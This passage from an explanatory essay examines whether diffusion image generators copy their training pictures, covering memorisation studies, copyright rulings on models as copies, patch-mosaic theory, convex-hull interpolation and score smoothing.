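Small training sets and long training therefore both produce copies. A program that makes 300,000 adjustments from 300 faces uses each face many times. Larger models also have more spare capacity, which Nasr and colleagues suggest is one reason Imagen copied more than Stable Diffusion. Captions can also lead to copying. When a distinctive phrase nearly always accompanies one picture, as with the print shops' phrase and its sofa, the model can learn to produce that picture in response to the phrase.

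Some pictures also seem easier to memorise than others, for reasons nobody has fully explained. Nasr and colleagues found that their small diffusion models had memorised 1,280 pictures, and a generator of a different design had memorised 361. The two sets had 244 pictures in common, when only about 10 would be expected by chance.

The usual remedy is to remove duplicates before training. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained again, the number of copied pictures fell from 1,280 to 986. They called this drop modest but expected a larger one in big models, where copying followed duplication more closely. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of research on the safety of diffusion models, also lists removing duplicates as a defence. A training method that limits how much any single example can change the weights, and adds noise to each change, is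 in principle a stronger defence, but training failed when Nasr and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10.

Copying will not simply disappear as generators improve. Among the generators that Nasr and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, the better ones tended to memorise more. Companies can refuse certain requests and filter outputs to keep copies from reaching users, but filtering leaves the model's weights unchanged.

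### The Snoopy problem

Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't stop a model from learning to draw Snoopy from a thousand different drawings of him. The drawings differ in pose, background and season, so none count as duplicates, but they all show a white dog with black ears and a big round nose, and their captions all contain his name. In training, the differences between the drawings push the weights in different directions and largely cancel out, while the shared features push them the same way every time. The model can then draw Snoopy in a pose that nobody has drawn. It learns what coffee cups look like in the same way, but nobody owns their general appearance.

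Courts in the United States extend copyright to distinctive characters as well as individual drawings, so a picture can infringe even if it doesn't closely match any drawing in the training set. Copyright lawyers call this the Snoopy problem.

Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss a similar case, in which a user had OpenAI's DALL·E 3 depict Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, an English town. No such scene exists in *Star Wars*, and the pictures did not closely match any training image, so they don't count as memorisation. But Cooper and Grimmelmann concede in a note that the helmet alone might closely match a helmet in some training picture. Researchers generally compare whole images, so they would miss such a match.

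A model can draw Snoopy without having kept any one drawing of him, so the copying premise, taken literally, is false in his case. The clipart comparison also fails, because a library with a thousand Snoopys can supply only those thousand, while a generator can draw him from an angle the library lacks. But a cartoonist who objects that "it copied my character" has a point that studies of near-exact copies can't refute, because if the character itself is the work, the model has kept it.

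### Whether the model itself is a copy

The usual defence of AI companies is that the weights hold only statistical patterns, so any copying happens when a user prompts for it. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI by writing that if you measured a toothpick precisely enough and translated its length into text with a suitable code, you could find that day's New York Times in it.

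Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that what a model has memorised is inside the model. The book experiments show why the toothpick is a bad comparison. Whoever chooses the toothpick's code must already know the newspaper article, so the text comes from the code. A user who gives Llama 3.1 70B a few opening words gets a novel of more than 300 pages, so the rest of the text must come from the weights.

Their legal argument starts from the United States Copyright Act, which defines copies as objects from which someone can perceive or reproduce a work. A Blu-ray disc of *Barbie* is a copy because a player can show the film from it, and it would still be one in another file format or at a lower resolution. By the same reasoning, a model is a copy of whatever works it has memorised. Cooper and Grimmelmann don't conclude that such a copy is illegal, since the memorised work may be out of copyright or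 the use may be lawful for some other reason. Their conclusion applies work by work. On the measurements above, Llama 3.1 70B would be a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but not of *Sandman Slim*.

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a model contains copies, and they reached opposite answers. The English High Court ruled first, in the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial, leaving the claim that Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the United Kingdom. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying, whether or not the weights still contained its photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this argument. She held that the weights were the product of patterns and features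 learned in training, and that a model that had never stored a copyright work could not be an infringing copy.

The Munich regional court ruled against OpenAI and in favour of GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple requests, and the court inferred that the model contained them. Ahmed and colleagues summarise the ruling as saying that both the memorised text in the weights and the text in the outputs can be infringing copies.

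The two rulings conflict less than reported, because the courts had different evidence. GEMA could show the model reproducing the lyrics. Getty's surviving claim did not depend on the model having memorised any particular photograph, so the English court did not have to decide what follows when a model has memorised one. Nasr and colleagues had recovered about a hundred pictures from an early version of Stable Diffusion, and the owner of one of those would have had a stronger argument that the model contained a copy. The courts still disagree about how to describe a model's weights. The Munich court's reasoning is close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's, whose test is whether someone can extract the work from the model.

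Neither ruling is final. The Munich decision was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote in January 2026. Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to reverse its defeat, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. In a separate case before the European Union's top court, one of the court's advisers thinks Google may be held responsible for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported. That opinion concerns a chatbot's output, and the court need not follow it.

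Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in the first two US cases to reach a decision found that training a language model can be lawful. Both judges remarked that the writers who sued had brought no compelling evidence of copies in the outputs. Kadrey was one of those writers, and Cooper and colleagues could recover less than 0.4% of his novel *Sandman Slim* from each model they tested.

### The share of outputs that are copies

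No study has measured how often ordinary users receive copies, but searches of Stable Diffusion give a rough range. Nasr and colleagues recovered 109 pictures from 175 million outputs. Each picture appeared at least 10 times in 500 attempts, so at least 1,090 outputs were copies, or about six in a million. If all 500 attempts had produced copies, the share would be about three in ten thousand. The prompts targeted the most duplicated pictures, so near-exact copies of whole pictures are probably rarer in ordinary use, although the method would have missed any picture that appeared fewer than 10 times.

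If copied objects and backgrounds also count, the share rises to about the 1.88% that Somepalli and colleagues found, using an incomplete search on a 2022 model. Even if they missed several copies for each one they caught, most outputs would contain no detectable copied object. There is no comparable figure for text, because the book studies measure what a determined person can recover and are weak evidence of how often a chatbot recites a novel to someone who asked for something else.

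The copying premise is true of some works, including a few that a model stores almost whole, but it does not explain where most pictures come from. Dai and Gifford (2026) found in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* that many outputs do not depend on any single training work. If generators assemble those pictures from parts, the parts must be smaller than a whole object such as a sofa.

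## Recombination of image patches

The best evidence that some diffusion models build pictures from small parts is in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025). The paper gives a formula that takes a training set and some random noise and calculates, often very closely, the picture that a small diffusion model will make from that noise. The formula treats each picture as a mosaic of patches from the training set, which is close to what the assembly premise claims.

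### What a perfect model would do

The argument begins with a diffusion model that has learned its task perfectly. Its score function, the rule for changing each pixel at each noise level, then has an exact formula. Let $x$ be the noisy picture, treated as a list of pixel values, and let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the training pictures. The number $a$ measures how much of a picture remains under the noise, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. In training, the program makes a noisy version of a picture by multiplying it by $\sqrt{a}$ and adding random noise multiplied by $\sqrt{1-a}$. The ideal score is

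$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1-a}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bigl(\sqrt{a}\,y_i - x\bigr), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\sqrt{a}\,y_i\rVert^2/2(1-a)}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\lVert x-\sqrt{a}\,y_j\rVert^2/2(1-a)}}$$

The bracket is an arrow from the noisy picture to a faded copy of training picture $i$. The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the noisy picture was originally that training picture. It falls steeply as the distance between the two grows, and the denominator makes the weights add to 1. The factor in front strengthens the correction as the noise disappears. The ideal score is therefore a weighted average of arrows, one towards each picture in the training set.

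Suppose the training set contains only two pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, one white (every pixel is +1) and one black (every pixel is −1). At any given $a$, the relative probability of the two then depends only on $S$, the sum of the 64 pixel values in the noisy picture. White is $e^{2\sqrt{a}\,S/(1-a)}$ times as probable as black. Near the start, when $a$ is 0.01, a sum of 8 is an ordinary result for 64 random values, and it makes white about five times as probable as black. The score therefore moves the picture slightly towards white, which raises both the sum and the probability of white. By the time $a$ reaches 0.5, even an unchanged sum of 8 would make white more than six billion times as probable as black, so the picture ends up white.

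The weight on one training picture rises to 1 while the weights on the others fall to 0, and the noise turns into that picture. Kamb and Ganguli describe this as positive feedback, and it works the same way with any finite training set.

A diffusion model that follows the ideal score can produce only its training pictures. Adding noise turns each training picture into a cloud of noisy versions, and as the noise falls to zero, each cloud shrinks to the picture itself. The model runs this noising process exactly backwards, so at every noise level its pictures have the same distribution as the clouds. When no noise remains, only the training pictures are left, each equally likely.

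Any novelty in a diffusion model's output must therefore come from its failure to learn the ideal score. Most such failures are not useful, such as when a badly trained network produces a blur. Kamb and Ganguli looked for a kind of failure that produces sensible new pictures.

### Why each neighbourhood goes its own way

They found it in the design of convolutional networks, which process a picture by sliding small filters across it. This design imposes two constraints. Locality means the network's output for a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around that pixel. Equivariance means the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output.

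A network under these constraints can't compute the ideal score, because the weights depend on comparing the whole noisy picture with whole training pictures. For any given pixel, it must give the same output for all noisy pictures that match in the neighbourhood around that pixel, however much they differ elsewhere. Training penalises squared error, so the best output is the average of the correct outputs over all those pictures.

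That average has the same form as the ideal score, with patches in place of pictures. It covers every training patch of the same size as the neighbourhood. Each patch's weight depends on how closely it matches the neighbourhood, and its arrow points from the pixel's current value to the value at the centre of the patch. Because the rule is the same everywhere, the patches can come from any position in any training picture. The CIFAR-10 pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, so the training set gives about 51 million patches, one centred on each pixel.

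Kamb and Ganguli show that a model with equivariance alone could output only training pictures shifted up, down or sideways. A model with locality alone could combine regions of different pictures, but the top left corner of its output could use only the top left corners of training pictures. A model with both constraints can place a patch from any part of a training picture anywhere in its output.

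The feedback that turned the whole picture white now works separately in each neighbourhood. If one region of the noise looks slightly like sky, the score makes it look more like sky. A distant region shares no pixels with it, so it may turn into fur from a different photograph. Adjacent neighbourhoods overlap almost completely, so they have to match, and the patches join up.

Agreement can also spread beyond one neighbourhood, because each round of noise removal passes information a little way across the picture. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, measured how strongly separate points in a picture come to depend on each other. In small models, including one trained on handwritten digits, this dependence grew as predicted by a simple theory of Brownian motion, the random drifting of particles.

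Kamb and Ganguli also prove that, if the process settles down, each pixel in the finished picture has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch closest to that pixel's neighbourhood. The other pixels in the neighbourhood needn't match that patch, but they must be closer to it than to any other. They call such a picture a locally consistent patch mosaic.

### New pictures from one black and one white

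Suppose the training set consists of the all-black and all-white pictures, the neighbourhoods are 3 by 3 pixels, and the grid wraps around, so that the left edge adjoins the right and the top adjoins the bottom. Every 3-by-3 patch in the training set is then entirely black or entirely white. A neighbourhood is closer to the black patch when at least five of its nine pixels are black, so a picture is locally consistent if every pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood, which includes the pixel itself.

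A lone black dot on white fails, because eight of the nine pixels in the 3-by-3 patch centred on it are white. A vertical stripe one pixel wide also fails, because each of its pixels has only three black pixels in its patch. A stripe two pixels wide passes, because each of its pixels has six black pixels in its patch and each white pixel beside the stripe has six white ones. A solid black square fails at its corners, where only four of the nine pixels are black, but a 4-by-4 square without its corner pixels passes.

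On an 8-by-8 grid, a picture made of vertical stripes qualifies if every stripe is at least two pixels wide. There are 46 such pictures: 2 plain ones, 40 with one black stripe and one white stripe, and 4 with two stripes of each colour. The training set contains 2 of the 46. The number of qualifying pictures grows exponentially with the width of the grid, reaching about 4.9 million at 32 pixels, the width of a CIFAR-10 picture.

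Neither training picture contains a stripe, or even an edge between black and white. The stripes are still consistent with the assembly premise, because a person could make them by cutting up the two pictures and laying the strips side by side. But that person could also paste a single black dot on a white page, which the formula rules out. The formula therefore permits far more pictures than the training set contains, but far fewer than free cutting and pasting would.

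### Testing the formula on trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula on two convolutional networks, a ResNet and a U-Net. They trained each on four sets of tiny pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10), and celebrity faces (CelebA). They used a version of the diffusion process that adds no randomness after the initial noise, so the same noise always produces the same picture. This let them give the same noise to the network and the formula and compare the results pixel by pixel.

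The formula has one free setting, the size of the neighbourhood at each noise level, which Kamb and Ganguli chose to best match each network's behaviour. The size started large and shrank to 3 by 3 pixels for the last few steps, so the network settles the broad layout before the details. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024), which developed a similar patch-based account at about the same time, also found that the best patch size shrinks as the noise falls.

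The table gives the median r² over 100 noise samples. An r² of 1 means the prediction accounts for all the variation in the pixel values of the network's picture. The last column shows how well the ideal score, which only copies training pictures, predicts the same outputs.

| Network | Training set | Patch formula | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | Clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 |
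| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet | Faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | Digits | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | Clothing | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| U-Net | Faces | 0.90 | 0.55 |

A high r² is weak evidence by itself, since even the copying formula reaches 0.80 on clothing, presumably because small pictures of shirts look much alike. The gap between the two formulas on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence, because the photographs vary more and the patch formula still predicts individual outputs well. Kamb and Ganguli fitted the patch size to each network, but that is only one number per noise level, which couldn't produce the right picture by itself.

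Reproducing the U-Net's faces required a variant of the formula that takes patches only from the same position in the training pictures. Eyes and noses appear in nearly the same place in every CelebA photograph, and the U-Net can use information from the whole picture to determine a pixel's position. The ResNet can't, because its neighbourhoods never exceed 17 by 17 pixels.

The formula also explains why the networks trained on clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. It produced the same errors from the same noise. Late in the process, each neighbourhood is less than about five pixels across, so regions further apart than that turn into a leg or a sleeve without any information about how many the picture already has.

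The agreement doesn't mean that the network stores patches. The formula searches the training set at every step, but a trained network has only its weights. The main layers of the ResNet have about 3.5 million weights, while the CIFAR-10 training pictures contain about 154 million colour values. The network must have learned a compact rule that gives nearly the same answers as a search through all the patches.

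### Larger networks and later tests

Most modern image generators break the locality constraint by using attention, a mechanism that lets every part of a picture influence every other part. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a U-Net with attention that someone else had trained on CIFAR-10. The median r² fell to 0.77, against 0.48 for the copying formula. Some of the network's pictures were incoherent and closely matched the mosaic, while others showed coherent objects and looked little like it. In the largest group, the network seemed to have formed a recognisable object from the mosaic, often by sharpening a foreground shape and smoothing the background.

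*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a philosophical paper that reads machine learning through Heidegger, takes this as support for the assembly premise. It argues that diffusion models only appear original, since they mix and match patches, and that attention doesn't replace this mechanism. But 0.77 leaves much unexplained, and Kamb and Ganguli leave a full theory of attention to future work.

The gap looks larger in a later comparison. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) compares several formulas with a stronger CIFAR-10 network. Kamb and Ganguli's formula reached an r² of 0.66, and the best patch formula, which Niedoba and colleagues tuned themselves, reached 0.76. A Wiener filter, which uses no patches, reached 0.72. It predicts each pixel as a weighted sum of all the pixels, with weights calculated from how pixel values vary together across the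 training set. The best patch formula had a clearly smaller squared error than the filter, so the patches add something. But a second neural network agreed with the first at 0.93, and Niedoba and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial gap remains between the formulas and the networks.

How closely a network matches the patch formulas also depends on how long it is trained. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) trained U-Nets with attention and diffusion transformers, which rely on attention throughout, on 10,000 pictures at a time. After 30 passes through the training set, the patch formulas predicted the networks' outputs with a median r² between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the network and the pictures. After 400 passes the range was 0.80 to 0.92, and the researchers thought the visible difference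 was larger than the r² values indicate. Networks with attention therefore seem to behave like the patch formulas for part of training and then move away from them.

Researchers also disagree about why networks use small neighbourhoods. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute this to the training pictures, in which nearby pixels tend to have related values and distant ones don't. They found that a simple linear method, with no convolutional design, relies on similar neighbourhoods. On their account, the network's design affects quality but mainly serves to capture patterns already in the data.

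*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) argues that neither the statistics of the training pictures nor the size of the network's neighbourhoods fully explains how diffusion models make new images. Levine and Weiss trained slightly different U-Nets on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started each from the same noise. The standard version produced fairly realistic new faces. A version with larger neighbourhoods produced mostly copies, and one with smaller neighbourhoods produced distorted faces. The training pictures were identical, so their statistics can't explain the difference. Another version had neighbourhoods of the standard size but less capacity, and its faces were blurred, so neighbourhood size can't be the whole explanation either. Levine and Weiss conclude that the network's design has to suit the kind of picture it learns from.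 Their result limits what the patch theory explains, because patches can be combined in many ways and only some of the combinations look like faces.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to models in which each pixel takes one of a few fixed values, as in generators that build pictures from a list of tokens. Its formula compares patches by counting the pixels that differ. With eight possible values and 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the formula and the trained network gave the same most probable value 92% of the time for 3-by-3 patches, 89% for 5-by-5 and 82% for 7-by-7. With eight values, there are about 134 million possible 3-by-3 patches and about 10⁴⁴ possible 7-by-7 patches, so a training set covers a much smaller share of the larger ones.

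Bechara and colleagues also studied models that start with every pixel hidden and fill them in. In theory, the best local rule is a strict lookup, which finds the training patches that exactly match the visible pixels and copies the missing value from them. If nothing matches, the lookup gives no answer, but trained networks still fill in the pixel. Even where an exact match existed, a looser formula that gave some weight to near matches usually described the networks much better. The networks therefore did not follow strict lookup, the version of patch recombination most like taking an item from a clipart library.

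### Patches and clipart

A clipart program places each item whole, but Kamb and Ganguli's formula uses only the centre pixel's value from a patch, which may be just three pixels across. The neighbouring pixel may take its value from a patch in another picture.

Someone making a flyer picks a piece of clipart once, but the formula's choice of patches changes throughout the process. It recalculates all the weights at every noise level, with smaller neighbourhoods each time, so the patches that shaped a region early on may have no influence on its final pixels. For much of the process, each pixel moves towards an average of many patches.

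A clipart program is more flexible than the formula in one respect, because its user can alter items as well as move them, while the formula can only move patches.

Hunt and colleagues also found that networks trained on two sets of pictures with none in common produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Two clipart libraries that shared no items could not be used to make the same flyer. The networks' pictures seem to depend on what the patches in both sets have in common.

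So the formula supports a version of the assembly premise for small convolutional models, where the parts are patches of a few pixels. It doesn't support the clipart version, in which the parts are recognisable items with identifiable sources. It also doesn't support the novelty premise, because most of the striped pictures weren't in the training set.

### How small a piece can be

A large training set probably includes a pixel of almost every colour. If a piece can be as small as one pixel, every digital picture, including a photograph that someone took this morning, consists of pieces of other pictures.

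The claim that a picture is made of pieces of other pictures is less informative when the pieces are smaller, because it excludes fewer possible pictures. In the black and white example, an 8-by-8 grid allows 256 patterns of vertical stripes. With one-pixel patches, all 256 are locally consistent with the training set. With 3-by-3 patches 46 patterns qualify, with 5-by-5 patches 28, and with 7-by-7 patches 18. When the patch covers the whole picture, only the two training pictures qualify, and the claim becomes the same as the copying premise.

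Hunt and colleagues ran a more precise test on photographs. They added noise to a training picture and to a picture outside the training set, then restored both with formulas that used patches of different sizes. With patches 5 pixels wide, the two results were about equal in quality, but neither was good. With patches 7 pixels wide, the formula restored both pictures accurately. With patches 15 pixels wide, it restored the training picture perfectly but failed on the other one.

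Training patches of 5 or 7 pixels account for an unseen photograph about as well as for one in the training set, even though the unseen photograph was not derived from the training pictures. Patches that small therefore show only that the two photographs are of the same kind. A 15-pixel patch does identify its source, but at that size the formula is copying.

In the theory behind this experiment, the change depends on how much information a noisy neighbourhood carries about which picture it came from. Identifying one picture among 10,000 takes about 13 bits. If a neighbourhood carries more than that, the formula reproduces the training picture it came from, and if it carries less, the formula averages over several candidates and can produce new pictures. Hunt and colleagues found that the best patch size is close to this threshold, and that networks early in training stay near it as the noise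 falls. The pictures that the formula explains best are therefore made of pieces about as large as they can be without identifying their source.

This threshold depends on the training set and the noise level, so no single patch size marks the point where recombination turns into copying. The same patch size also covers different amounts of a picture in different systems. A patch 7 pixels wide covers about 5% of a 32-by-32 picture, which could be enough for an eye. Kamb and Ganguli and their successors tested their formulas on pictures at most 64 pixels across. Stable Diffusion's first version made much larger pictures in latent space, where one position represents a square of 8 by 8 pixels, so a 3-by-3 patch of positions would cover 24 by 24 pixels of the finished picture.

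## Interpolation and generalisation

A critic can accept that generators store few whole pictures, and that patches a few pixels wide can't identify a source, and still argue that generators only interpolate. On this view, every output lies between the training pictures, so nothing in it is really new. Whether that is true depends on what "between" means. The critic may mean that a generator averages pixels, that it moves between points in latent space, that its outputs stay within the outer limits of the training data, or that it fills gaps on the surface where realistic pictures lie.

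### Blending pixels and blending descriptions

Averaging a photo of a dog facing left with one of a dog facing right produces two faint, overlapping dogs. Image generators don't usually produce pictures like that, so pixel averaging is a poor description of what they do.

Blending in latent space avoids the overlap, which is why Sobel compared the result to a tangelo, a hybrid fruit. Sobel's example is a picture halfway between pointillism and abstract expressionism. That style has no name, but a model can find its position in latent space and draw it.

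A user can make a generator interpolate between two pictures in latent space, but this is a weak criticism because the halfway picture may contain a face that has never been photographed. People who type prompts don't choose two pictures to blend, so the claim that generators always interpolate has to be about the training set as a whole.

### Inside or outside the convex hull

One exact version of that claim uses the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For a scatter of dots on paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every colour value, so a CIFAR-10 photograph is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The pixel-space hull of a training set contains every overlay that someone could make by blending any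 number of its pictures in any proportions.

The training set in the previous section's example is one black and one white picture. Its hull contains only plain greys, so every striped picture that the patch formula can produce lies outside it. A program can therefore produce pictures outside the hull by recombining small pieces of its training pictures.

Ordinary photographs lie outside the hull too. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) defined interpolation as falling inside the hull and extrapolation as falling outside, and argued that interpolation almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions. They start from a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the earlier ones unless there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$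 of them. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and a number with 459 digits for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture.

Photographs aren't scattered evenly, so the researchers also tested real ones. They ran 50,000 training pictures from CIFAR-10 through an image classifier that turns each picture into 512 learned features, then kept 10, 20 or 30 of those features, chosen at random. The share of new pictures that fell inside the hull was 92% with 10 features, 21% with 20 and zero with 30. With a million training pictures from ImageNet, the shares were 90%, 26% and 1%. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) had already reported that test images lie well outside the hull, both in pixels and in the features that networks learn.

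These experiments do not show that AI art generators extrapolate, or that extrapolating would make them inventive. The new pictures were ordinary photographs that researchers had held back from training. Lying outside the hull is also not evidence of inventiveness, because a grid of random static lies outside it too.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull is the wrong test. Two sensors might measure the tilt of a line, one responding most strongly at 30 degrees and the other at 60. A tilt of 45 degrees is between the two in the ordinary sense. But if you plot one sensor's reading against the other's, the tilts trace a curve, and the middle of a curve doesn't lie on the straight line joining its ends, so the hull test would count 45 degrees as extrapolation.

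Bonnasse-Gahot studied classifiers' internal representations of pictures instead of the raw pixels. The classifiers' last layer held 128 numbers for each picture, which Bonnasse-Gahot compressed through a bottleneck and then reconstructed. With a bottleneck of 8 numbers, and sometimes only 4, the classifiers were as accurate as before. In that smaller space, most of the new pictures lay inside the convex hull of the training pictures.

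Balestriero and colleagues had warned against drawing conclusions from compressed data. No corner of a cube lies between the other corners, but when they flattened the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube onto a page, many landed between others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly meets this objection, because the compression kept what the classifier needed. But sorting pictures into ten categories takes much less information than drawing one. An image generator presumably needs far more than eight dimensions, and the hull contains fewer new pictures as dimensions are added.

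Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training examples was a better predictor than the hull of whether a classifier would get a new picture right. Closeness is nearer to what critics seem to mean by interpolation. Almost all possible grids of pixels look like static, and researchers think of the realistic ones as a thin curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all grids. The training examples are points scattered on this surface, and interpolating in this sense means reaching a point on the surface in a gap between them.

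### Two training points on a line

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works out how a diffusion model might come to fill such gaps. Zhengdao Chen, a researcher at Google, starts with pictures that consist of a single number and a training set of just two, −1 and +1. Training adds random noise with variance $v$ to them. If $x$ is the noisy value, the exact score is

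$$s(x) = \frac{\tanh(x/v) - x}{v}$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to +1 in an S-shaped curve. $\tanh(x/v)$ is the probability that the noisy value came from +1 minus the probability that it came from −1, so it is the best guess at the original value. The score points from the noisy value towards that guess.

When little noise is left, the guess changes abruptly at zero. At $v = 0.01$, the score is about +75 at $x = 0.01$ and −75 at $x = -0.01$. A sample slightly to the right of zero goes to +1 and one slightly to the left goes to −1, so the model can only copy its training examples, as every exact learner does.

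Chen trained small networks to imitate this score and found that they flattened the cliff. Their curves closely matched a simpler rule:

$$\hat{s}(x) = \begin{cases} (1 - x)/v & \text{if } x \ge 1-\delta \\ (-1 - x)/v & \text{if } x \le -(1-\delta) \\ \dfrac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\dfrac{x}{v} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Within a distance $\delta$ of a training point, the smoothed score pulls a sample towards that point as before. In the wide middle region the pull is much weaker. At $v = 0.01$ with $\delta = 0.2$, the score at $x = 0.01$ is 0.25, compared with 75 without smoothing.

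In Chen's analysis, $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to the square root of $v$. The table assumes that $\delta = 2\sqrt{v}$. It shows where a sample that has reached $x = 0.1$ at a variance of 0.16 goes under each score as the noise falls to zero.

| Noise variance left | Position, exact score | Position, smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
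| 0.0025 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The exact score returns a training example, while the smoothed score produces 0.5, which wasn't in the training set. In general, a sample at position $x$ in the middle region at a given noise level ends at $x/(1-\delta)$, so samples starting at different places in that region end at different places between −1 and +1.

However, most samples don't land in the middle region. If the positions at variance 0.16 follow the noisy training data, only about 2% of them lie between −0.2 and 0.2, where the smoothed score keeps them away from the training points. The other 98% still end at −1 or +1. With stronger smoothing, $\delta = \sqrt{v}$, about 16% end in between. The example shows how new points can arise, but not how often a real generator produces them.

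Networks smooth the score because a mistake in the middle barely raises the training error. At $v = 0.01$, only about one noisy training value in 3.5 million falls between −0.5 and 0.5, so training rarely tests the network's answer there. A steep cliff also needs large weights, and Chen used weight decay, a common training method that penalises them. Chen proves that the smoothed rule has nearly the least total bend of all rules with a training error below a given small limit. Networks that Chen trained without weight decay smoothed the score too.

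### Why the new pictures are not blurred

Smoothing need not make pictures blurry, and adding a second dimension to the example shows why. The training points are now at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), on a horizontal line, and noise pushes samples above or below the line as well as along it.

Both training points have height 0, so the exact score in the vertical direction is $-y/v$. This is linear in $y$, so smoothing leaves it unchanged. A sample that starts at (0.1, 0.4) when the variance is 0.16 falls to height 0.2 at variance 0.04 and 0.1 at variance 0.01. It finishes at (0.5, 0), a new point with no noise left in it. Smoothing weakens the pull towards particular training examples but not the pull towards the line they lie on.

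Stopping the exact process early, at variance 0.01, would instead leave the same sample at about (0.76, 0.1), still noisy and on its way to (1, 0). Chen points out that early stopping only gives training examples with added noise.

When the numbers are pixels, the point halfway along a straight line between two photographs is an overlay, like the two faint dogs. To make a new realistic picture, the model has to follow a curved surface. Chen tested this by training networks on points spaced evenly around a circle. The networks joined neighbouring points with nearly straight lines, which made a polygon. With 4 points on a circle of radius 1, the middle of each side is only 0.71 from the centre, but with 32 points it is 0.995. Straight-line blending therefore does little harm when the examples are close together, but the harm grows as they get farther apart.

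Chen also trained small networks on points from curved surfaces in up to 20 dimensions, and the new points again fell along the surface. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, and image generators use much more elaborate networks, so Chen calls the setting "vastly simplified". The evidence that smoothing happens in full-sized generators is more indirect.

Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, describe the same effect through the weights in the exact score. On their account, a trained network behaves as if several neighbouring pictures shared the weight that the exact score ends up giving to one, so a sample moves towards the stretch of surface where those pictures lie. They also built a setting that spreads the weight more widely. Some spreading is useful, but too much lets distant pictures influence the sample,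 which then drifts off the surface.

### Two models with no picture in common

If generators learn the surface itself, two models trained on different samples from it should end up alike. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They shrank the CelebA photographs to 80 by 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates, and drew two sets with no picture in common. They trained one network on each set and gave both networks the same noise. Then they repeated the experiment with sets ranging from one picture to 100,000.

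With 1 to 100 pictures in each set, each network returned near-copies from its own set, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training pictures but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that no longer looked like the closest pictures in either set. A much smaller network trained on two sets of 20,000 bedroom photographs, at 32 by 32 pixels, gave the same result. In one published example, however, the same noise led the two networks to different faces, and their paths separated about halfway through.

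Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that models trained on sets with no images in common produced nearly the same picture. Two clipart libraries with no items in common should not do this. If two people with separate libraries followed the same instructions for a flyer, both flyers would have a dog in the top left corner, but not the same dog. The dogs would match only if the libraries held near-duplicates, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues had removed from their training images.

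The result is strong evidence against the idea that a well-trained generator takes recognisable items from its training set. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the generator takes patches of a few pixels, because any two large sets of photographs largely share such patches. Hunt and colleagues found that their patch formulas, which use no neural network, also gave nearly the same picture from two separate training sets.

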